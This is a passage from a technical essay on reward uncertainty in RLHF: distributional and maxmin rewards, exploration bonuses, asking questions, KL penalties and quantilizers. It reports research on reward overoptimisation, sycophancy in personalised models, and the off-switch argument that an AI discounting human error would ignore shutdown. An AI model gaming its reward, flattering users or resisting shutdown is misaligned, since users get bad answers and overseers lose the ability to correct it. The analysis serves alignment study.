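Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible rewards for each reply. The range represents differences between people or between criteria rather than a shortage of data.

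They tested the method on Anthropic's public dataset, where raters judged some pairs of replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A reward model could predict the criterion from the prompt, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then trained reward models with 7 billion parameters, leaving the criterion out of the input. To test the models, they collected 187 pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chat model into giving harmful answers.

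| Reward model | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, normal distribution, average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both, normal distribution, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, ten grades, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, ten grades, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

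With ten grades, ranking replies by the low quantile instead of the average cut the rate of harmful choices by more than half without reducing helpfulness. The improvement over the ordinary single-score model is smaller, because both distributional models did worse than that model when they ranked replies by the average. For the normal distribution, the gain over the single score is 9 of the 187 pairs. The team did not train a chat model against these rewards, so the results show only which of two finished replies each reward ranks higher.

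The method also detected the mixture of criteria. The normal-distribution model attributed 0.89 of the variation in reward to the replies themselves for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined.

Optimising a low quantile gives a near-veto to whichever criterion scores a reply lowest. Few people would object to this veto when the reply explains how to cut down a stop sign. But the same rule would count against a frank answer about recreational drugs that some raters consider useful and others irresponsible. The spread of rewards shows that the raters disagree, but somebody still has to decide whose objection should prevail.

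### When a variance penalty works against a minority

In the grants example, the variance across people is 0.64 for A and 4.0 for B. Subtracting half the variance, as Coste and colleagues did in their best-of-n tests, gives A 1.28 and B 0. This penalty selects A even though B has the higher average, so the 20 people who need the paragraph don't get it. Taking the minimum across the two groups selects B, because its worst-off group gets 1 instead of 0. Trainers describe both rules as risk-averse, but the rules lead to opposite choices here.

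The variance penalty can even lower a reply's score because the reply helps a minority more. Suppose a reply is worth $v$ more to a share $p$ of people than to everybody else. This extra value changes the penalised score by

$$p\,v - \lambda\, p(1-p)\,v^2$$

With $p$ = 0.2 and $\lambda$ = 0.5, the contribution peaks at $v$ = 1.25 and is negative above 2.5. B is worth 5 more to the people who need a grant, so their strong preference for B lowers its score. The majority's mild dislike of B has little effect on this result.

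This happens only if the variance reflects differences between people, as it does when the trainer uses a distributional reward model or an ensemble whose members learned from different groups. Five reward models trained on the same pooled comparisons would probably all learn that A wins 59 per cent of the time, and they would disagree little about B. The minority would still lose, but because of the Borda ranking rather than the penalty.

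Comparisons do not determine how severe the penalty is either. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that if a reward model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response, multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all predicted choices unchanged. The choice made with a given $\lambda$ therefore depends on an arbitrary scale, as it does for an ensemble.

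Fang and colleagues' solution is to ask whether each reply exceeds two fixed standards, such as "acceptable" and "good". If the standards are set at 0 and 1, and 84 per cent of judgements put a reply above 0 while 50 per cent put it above 1, a normal distribution fitted to those judgements must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Fang and colleagues took the judgements from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. Their method improved results on four datasets with split votes, but the common scale came from these models, not from the people who disagreed.

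### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the minimum to groups of people. If $r_u$ is the reward function of group $u$, they look for the policy that maximises

$$\min_u\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_u] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The trainer needs to know which comparisons came from the same rater, but not which group each rater belongs to. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. It then retrains each model on its own raters and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Each round of policy training then raises the reward of the group that is currently worst off.

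In the main experiments, GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with different preferences. A single reward model predicted both groups' choices about equally well when the groups were the same size (67 and 70 per cent accuracy). When one group was ten times larger, accuracy was 72 per cent for the larger group and 42 per cent for the smaller, which is worse than guessing.

The team then trained 7-billion-parameter policies. GPT-4 judged, by each group's standards, whether the policies' replies to 50 prompts were better than the starting model's. The table averages the win rates over three pairs of groups.

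| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, first group twice as large | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Single reward, first group six times as large | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, first group ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |

MaxMin helped the smaller group a good deal, and the larger group's win rate was never more than about a point lower than with a single-reward policy. However, Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have trained MaxMin on groups of equal size. Compared with the single-reward policy trained on equal groups, MaxMin's advantage for the second group is 4.3 points, which could be chance with so few prompts.

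The small loss in average reward also depends on one reply being able to satisfy different wishes. In a smaller test, 80 per cent of the simulated raters wanted film reviews to be positive and 20 per cent wanted them to be short, and a review can easily be both. When wishes conflict, maximising the minimum reward can greatly reduce the average. Suppose reply C is a bare link to the university's website, worth 0.1 to everybody. Maximising the minimum selects C over A because the worst-off group gets 0.1 instead of 0, but the average falls from 1.6 to 0.1. The choice would be the same if only one person in a thousand needed a grant, so a tiny group that dislikes almost everything could determine how the model responds to everyone.

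### The case for the average

Shirali and colleagues defend the average by arguing that comparisons cannot justify using the minimum. The problem is again that the groups' rewards have no common zero. In the grants example, adding 3 to both of the minority's rewards changes none of its choices, but maximising the minimum then selects A instead of B. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the choices. Weighting people equally makes this sum the average, and they think any other weights would need a strong justification.

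A trainer who can defend a common zero across people can still use the minimum. The average also needs a common scale. If people who need a grant answer hesitantly, a Bradley-Terry model will assign them weak preferences.

The average may not be fair either. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of users value a long summary at 4, another third value a short one at 4, and nobody else values either. Everyone values a medium summary at 1. The long and short summaries each average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1, so maximising the average means choosing a summary that is worth nothing to two-thirds of users. Shirali and colleagues say Borda count promotes mediocrity by choosing the medium summary, but someone who cares about the worst-off might call that a decent compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences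 could be dangerous.

### A different reply for each person

Personalisation avoids much of this conflict. The model can tell users who need a grant about grants and give the others reply A, which raises the average in the example from 2.0 to 2.8. Few users supply enough ratings to train a personal reward model. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), current methods therefore describe each user by a few numbers, such as weights on shared reward components, estimated from a handful of choices.

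The benefit of personalisation depends on knowing who is asking. A new user's first message may give no sign of money trouble, and the model then has to use a general rule. Personalisation also suits differences in taste better than disputes about facts or harm. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) warns of echo chambers, and *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) cites tests of ten leading models in which sycophancy was one of the main failures of personalised replies, sometimes in cases where agreeing with the user was harmful. A reward learned from one person's approval includes that person's mistakes, and there are no other raters to dilute them.

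### Keeping several acceptable replies

Another option is to stop looking for a single best reply. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that forcing raters to choose creates a winner even when several replies are fine. For example, a model asked when Malaysia became independent could answer 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

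In one study, 20 Malaysian participants judged language models' replies to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work, based on local online discussions. Each prompt came with three replies. Three participants judged each reply as acceptable or not and explained why, and they could accept all three replies or none. For 85 prompts (79 per cent), two or more participants accepted at least two of the replies. Choosing a single best reply to these prompts would discard others that most of their judges found acceptable. In one case, all three participants accepted practical advice about expressing solidarity with Gaza at work, and two also accepted a reply that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

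The 79 per cent figure mostly reflects how lenient the participants were. They accepted 65 per cent of the replies they saw. If each of them had accepted every reply with that probability, regardless of its content, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved replies. The written explanations are better evidence that people had reasons for accepting the losing replies, but Chua and colleagues present only a few examples. They describe the study as a diagnosis, not a survey of Malaysian opinion, and they don't propose a training method.

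A simple version of such a method follows from the exact solution to the RLHF objective. If all acceptable replies receive the same reward, training preserves their relative probabilities from the starting model and only makes unacceptable replies rarer. That keeps both 1957 and 1963 available. But the method ignores how much a reply matters to someone. If everybody finds both A and B acceptable, the people who need a grant hear about it only as often as the starting model mentioned it.

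### Data that separate error from differing values

The choice between these positions matters only if people really disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that anonymous forced choices cannot establish whether they do. An even split could mean that everyone wavers, that there are two firm camps, or that nobody has a preference but the form required an answer. The data would look the same in all three cases, however many people took part.

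Asking the same people again reveals the camps. Let $\tau$ be the variance between people in their average answer, with the two possible answers counted as +1 and −1. Then

$$P(\text{two people disagree}) - P(\text{one person disagrees with themselves}) = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

If two raters disagree 40 per cent of the time and a rater asked twice gives different answers 15 per cent of the time, $\tau$ is 0.5, and most of the disagreement is lasting. The figures would be 50 and 0 per cent with two firm and equal camps, and both would be 50 per cent if everybody wavered. Letting raters abstain then distinguishes wavering from having no preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested these results only on simulated data, and they assume that a person's two answers are independent once that person's views are taken into account. A rater who remembers the first answer will seem more consistent than they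 are.

Even lasting disagreement can come from a factual mistake, since a rater who wrongly believes that universities always accept old credits will favour the same wrong reply every time. Disagreement can also come from the task itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that most disagreements in the datasets they examined came from factors such as unclear prompts or the style of the replies. Before treating a split as a conflict of values, a trainer could clarify the request, give both groups the university's rules on credits and ask them to choose again. Raters who then change their minds had the facts wrong, but those who still disagree may want different things, and a penalty on their disagreement would favour some of them over others.

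## When is it better to ask, explore or optimise less?

Lowering the scores of doubtful replies can favour unhelpful ones, even when the doubt concerns facts rather than values. Suppose the user who was thinking of leaving a job for university asks whether to live off savings or take a loan. A detailed answer has a mean score of 1.5 across an ensemble of reward models and a variance of 2. A polite refusal to give financial advice has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.05, because refusals resemble one another and the reward models were trained on many of them. The detailed answer scores higher if the trainer subtracts half the variance (0.5 against about 0.28), but the refusal scores higher if the trainer subtracts all of it (0.25 against −0.5).

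For the same reason, a penalty probably favours hedged and formulaic replies, such as "it depends on your circumstances", because they resemble thousands of replies in the training data. The experiments on risk-averse training did not test this, since they compared scores and win rates, which do not separate evasive replies from other weak ones. The nearest evidence is Eisenstein and colleagues' news summaries, which became shorter and stopped including numbers, but this also happened with single reward models, so the penalty cannot have been the main cause.

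A penalty can also keep the reward model uncertain. If the policy stops writing an unfamiliar kind of reply, raters never see one, and the reward model gets no data on whether such replies are good. Raters can reject a reply that the reward model overrates, because the policy will write it, but they can't correct a penalty that wrongly suppresses a good reply they never see. This matters only if somebody is still collecting labels.

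### Exploring while new labels arrive

The theoretical case for pessimism assumes a fixed set of comparisons. If raters can judge new replies during training, reinforcement learning theory usually recommends optimism instead, which means trying the option that looks best under the most favourable estimate consistent with the data. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) explains that this works because the option either earns a high reward or produces data that corrects the estimate.

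Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, put both attitudes into one formula, in which only a sign changes. They choose the reward function

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \big\{ \ell(r) - s\,\alpha\,J^*(r) \big\}$$

Here $\ell(r)$ is the standard Bradley-Terry loss, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the extra term, and $J^*(r)$ is the highest value of the RLHF objective (reward minus KL penalty) that any policy could reach if $r$ were the true reward. The sign $s$ is +1 when new labels will be collected and −1 when the data are fixed.

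Suppose a familiar reply to the university question scores 0. Another reply, which suggests sitting in on a lecture before deciding, appears in almost no comparisons. Two reward functions fit the data equally well, but the first scores this reply at +2 and the second at −1. Ignoring the KL penalty, the best policy would score 2 under the first function and 0 under the second, where it could give the familiar reply instead. With $s$ = +1, the method selects the first function, the policy suggests the lecture, and raters judge the suggestion. If they dislike it, the first function's loss rises until the method stops selecting that function. With $s$ = −1, the method selects the second function and the policy never suggests the lecture. The pessimistic reward model PET has an objective of nearly the same form as the $s$ = −1 version.

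Like the worst-case rules, the formula needs a zero point that comparisons do not supply. Mei and colleagues fix it by requiring the replies of some chosen "calibration" policy to average zero. This also removes the need for a separate reward model. Under the best policy $\pi_r$ for a reward $r$, the quantity $r - \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so its average over the calibration replies equals $J^*$. The reward part of that average is zero, which leaves

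$$J^*(r) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{cal}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

The trainer only has to add one term to the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss. This term moves the policy away from the calibration replies with fresh data and towards them with fixed data.

The fixed zero is essential. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that, under the KL penalty, a bonus of $J^*$ without it leaves the trainer with the same policies as before. Under several related penalties, the bonus even favours replies that the starting model already writes often. They add that the working versions of these methods avoid the problem through their approximations and adaptations.

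XPO, a method from Xie and colleagues, adds a similar bonus to DPO and compares each new reply with one from the starting model. Ordinary online DPO has no such bonus and relies on the policy's own randomness to produce something new. For any small KL coefficient $\beta$, Xie and colleagues construct a case with two possible replies in which the starting model rarely writes the better one. With some fixed probability, online DPO then stays at least 1/8 short of the best achievable value for $\frac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 260 rounds at $\beta$ = 0.02 and 134,000 at $\beta$ = 0.01. The number of comparisons XPO needs does not grow exponentially in this way, provided that the trainer can solve XPO's optimisation problem, which becomes harder as $\beta$ shrinks.

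In practice the gains have been small. After three rounds of training an 8-billion-parameter model, XPO had a win rate of 29.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat replies, compared with 27.3 per cent for DPO without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, another chat test, XPO scored 27.2 and DPO 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can move these win rates by 3 to 4 points, so chance could explain both differences. Mei and colleagues' method led DPO by 2 points on AlpacaEval 2 after one round, but both had a win rate of 22.2 per cent after three.

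Li and colleagues directly compared the bonuses, including the one used in SELM, a similar method. The table shows how often each trained model's replies beat those of its starting model. A reward model supplied the training labels.

| Bonus added to DPO | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| Mei and colleagues | 78.6% | 71.6% |
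| Li and colleagues (three versions) | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

The three older bonuses helped about as often as they hurt. The clearest benefit of exploration came in a separate mathematics test. Li and colleagues took about 12,000 problems that the starting model had failed to solve in two attempts and used a program to check the answers. On three sets of test problems, models trained with DPO solved an average of 56.9 per cent at least once in 16 attempts, while those trained with Li and colleagues' bonuses averaged 61.9 to 62.8 per cent. Exploration therefore seems most worthwhile when good replies are rare and easy to recognise, but in open-ended conversation they are often rare and hard to recognise.

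Exploration also depends on which reply raters compare the new one with. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out that comparing every new reply with one from a fixed, poor policy yields little information, and proves that this can make learning exponentially slow. Suppose a new reply is worth either 5 or 6 points more than the poor policy's reply. Raters would prefer it 99.3 or 99.8 per cent of the time respectively, and those rates are hard to tell apart. If raters instead compared it with a reply worth 5 points more than the poor one, the figures would be 50 and 73 per cent. The paper therefore lets the comparison policy improve during training. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) does something similar, drawing one reply from the current policy and the other from the previous one, and extends the uncertainty bonus to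 penalties other than KL.

A trainer can also explore without rewarding the policy for strange replies. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a reward model of about nine billion parameters with a small addition that lets it give one reply many alternative scores. The spread of these scores helps determine which replies go to raters. Whether this saves labels depends on how well the spread estimates the reward model's uncertainty. Gleave and Irving gained nothing by labelling the comparisons on which their ensemble disagreed most.

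None of this corrects a mistake that raters share. If most of them prefer the confident false answer about university credits, optimistic exploration will find more answers like it sooner, and each new label will reinforce the mistake. When the feedback comes from real users instead of paid raters, a failed experiment also means that someone has received bad advice.

### Asking

A direct question can settle some doubts at once. Suppose that telling the user to resign and enrol is worth 3 if they have savings and −1 if they do not, and that the chance of savings is 0.6. Suggesting an evening course is worth 1 either way. The advice to resign has an expected reward of 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4. A trainer who looks only at the worst case chooses the evening course and gets 1. If the chat model first asks about savings and then gives the better advice, the expected reward is

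$$0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 1 = 2.2$$

Choosing with the answer is therefore worth 0.8 more than the best choice without it, so asking is better if the delay and annoyance take away less than 0.8.

The value of asking falls quickly as the answer becomes less reliable. If the answer is right 80 per cent of the time, the expected reward is 1.8 and the question is worth 0.4. If it is right 60 per cent of the time, the question is worth nothing, because an answer of "no savings" leaves the two kinds of advice with the same expected reward.

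The same calculation applies when a trainer pays a rater to settle a doubtful comparison. In this example, a rater who is right 84 per cent of the time is worth consulting, but one who tends to make the same errors as the reward model is not. A stronger judge, such as an expert or a larger language model, costs more per case, so consulting one makes sense only for the cases most likely to be wrong. Since *WildReward* was more accurate where its scores differed most, a judge who checked only the pairs with small score differences would find more errors per case than one who checked everything, but would never see a confident false answer that had a large lead.

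Training a chat model to ask questions is also difficult because a question doesn't help the user until the next turn. If raters score single replies, they might give the question about savings 0 and the immediate advice 1.4. A reward for the whole conversation would give the question 2.2, or 1.76 if the trainer multiplies later rewards by 0.8, the lowest multiplier Google's researchers used for their chatbots. Both figures exceed 1.4, so asking is worthwhile in this example. How often that is true in real conversations has to be measured, and a user who wanted a quick opinion may leave before answering.

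According to a well-known argument, an uncertain system would ask without being told to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. If the plan is worth an unknown amount $u$ to the person, acting at once is worth $\mathbb{E}[u]$ and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows $u$ and stops the plan only when it is harmful, waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(u, 0)]$, which is never less than either alternative. With the numbers for resigning, acting is worth 1.4 and waiting is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so the robot has a reason to let the person decide.

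The result depends on the person's judgement. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $\epsilon$, waiting is worth $1.8 - 2.2\epsilon$, which is less than 1.4 once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 18 per cent. Above that rate, a robot that accounted for the person's errors would calculate a higher expected value for ignoring the switch.

It also depends on the robot having something to learn, and michaelcohen believes the robot will run out of things it can expect to learn fairly quickly. By then, it needs to have a good understanding of what people want. Rohin Shah replied that this understanding need not be perfect, since a household robot can clean regularly without finding the ideal schedule. But Shah also accepted that a very capable AI maximising expected utility over the right set of goals would prevent people from shutting it down. He called such a system aligned but not corrigible,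 meaning it would pursue the right goals but not accept correction.

Ordinary RLHF does not meet this argument's starting assumption, because its objective contains a single score for each reply, not a set of beliefs about the user's goals that the user's answer to a question could change. A chat model trained this way asks questions if they receive a higher reward, however uncertain the trainer may be.

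### Staying close to the starting model

Almost every RLHF trainer already uses one form of caution, the KL penalty. Coste and colleagues found that optimising cautiously against an ensemble of reward models reduced overoptimisation, and that adding a small KL penalty prevented it. Whether the penalty is enough without an estimate of uncertainty depends on how large the reward model's rare errors can be.

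In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that the penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose that an error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ and has nothing to do with true quality. Errors above a million then occur in one reply out of a trillion. Let the policy choose such a reply once in a thousand times and otherwise behave like the starting model. Its average score rises by at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. The KL divergence is about

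$$0.001 \times \log\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-12}} - 0.001 \approx 0.02$$

With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the policy gains 1,000 in proxy reward for a penalty of 0.002, but its true quality does not improve. If the reward errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL divergence of 0.02 could raise the average error by at most 0.2.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit. The tails looked light in the existing reward models they examined. That is reassuring about this failure, but it does not cover the errors behind ordinary overoptimisation, which depend on the kind of text the policy writes. Capping the reward would also prevent the unlimited gain in the example, but it would treat all replies above the cap as equally good.

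A stricter penalty is another option. The chi-squared penalty of Huang and colleagues (2024) uses the ratio of a reply's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, whereas KL uses the logarithm of that ratio. In the example, the ratio is a billion for one reply in a thousand, so it averages about a million. At a coefficient of 0.1, the penalty is about 100,000, far more than the gain of 1,000. According to Barla and colleagues, this method, like the pessimistic methods, is guaranteed to roughly match well-covered policies, even with complex models. But the guarantee assumes that the starting model wrote the replies in the comparison data, which is often false. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, the replies came from a pool of models that included GPT-4.

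Both penalties measure distance from the starting model, but the reward model is reliable near its own training data, which may differ from the starting model's replies. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that this makes the strength of a KL penalty hard to set, because a strong penalty also keeps the policy away from good replies that the reward model could score correctly. They also object that uncertainty penalties lower the scores of familiar replies as well as unfamiliar ones.

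Their method trains one network both to score replies and to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in the reward model's training data. It gives the lowest possible long-run value to any token that could not have come next in that data, and leaves the values of all other tokens unchanged. A reply counts as unsupported if it contains even one such token.

Dai and colleagues tested whether this distinction identifies the reward model's mistakes. They paired each reply written during RLHF with one from the starting model, then compared the reward model's choice with that of a gold model. The two agreed on 75.9 per cent of the pairs with supported replies, about the same as on ordinary test data, but on only 58.1 per cent with unsupported replies. The share of unsupported replies grew as training continued.

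Unlike the calibration tests, this check used replies from a policy that was optimising against the reward model. A quarter of the supported choices were still wrong. "Universities keep your credits on file" contains nothing unusual, so a method that detects unfamiliar wording will not flag it. The trainer also needs a probability cut-off below which text counts as impossible, because a language model gives almost every token a nonzero probability. Restricting the policy to supported text makes most sense when the data are fixed, good replies are well represented in them, and the worst errors lie outside them.

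### Stopping short of the maximum

The remaining approach accepts the reward model's ranking but optimises less strongly for it. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed choosing at random from the top fraction $q$ of the actions a trusted source would ordinarily take. To apply this to a chat model with $q$ = 0.1, a trainer could draw 100 replies from the starting model and send one of the ten highest-scoring at random.

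A quantiliser makes no reply more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the starting model. If the starting model writes something dangerous once in 100,000 replies, the quantiliser does so at most once in 10,000, even if the reward model gives every dangerous reply an enormous score. Errors matter only through their effect on the ranking, not their size, so heavy tails are harmless here. In the example above, replies with errors over a million would remain rarer than one in ten billion.

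Best-of-10 sampling has the same limit, since a reply is at most ten times as likely to be the best of ten draws as it is to appear in a single draw. But the quantiliser's replies lie on average at the 95th percentile of the starting model's scores, compared with the 91st for best-of-10. The quantiliser has the highest expected score of any policy that multiplies no reply's probability by more than ten.

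The strength of the guarantee depends on the starting model. If that model gives the false answer about credits 10 per cent of the time, a quantiliser with $q$ = 0.1 could give it every time. The limit is weaker still if the trainer applies the rule separately to each turn of a conversation. Over 20 turns, a particular conversation can become up to $10^{20}$ times as likely, so the limit gives no protection. Applying the rule once to whole conversations avoids this but requires generating many complete conversations, including the user's side. Quantilisers therefore suit cases where the starting model is already good, serious harm is rare, and a modest improvement is enough.

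Early stopping takes less computation, and Gao and colleagues found that it did as well as a KL penalty in their experiments, but it is hard to know when to stop. Barla and colleagues warn against relying on the loss on held-out comparisons, because predicting which of two existing replies people prefer is only loosely related to writing good ones. When Mei and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of DPO fell sharply after 1,000 steps, while that of their pessimistic method stayed level. Because those questions had correct answers, a trainer could have seen the fall and gone back to an earlier version of the model.

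For open-ended replies, the trainer has to ask people to compare them. With 400 comparisons at each checkpoint, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a drop of 10 points would be fairly clear but a drop of 2 could easily be noise. Stopping early works well against a collapse like those in the summary experiments, but a slow drift towards flattery could go unnoticed, especially if the raters enjoy being flattered.
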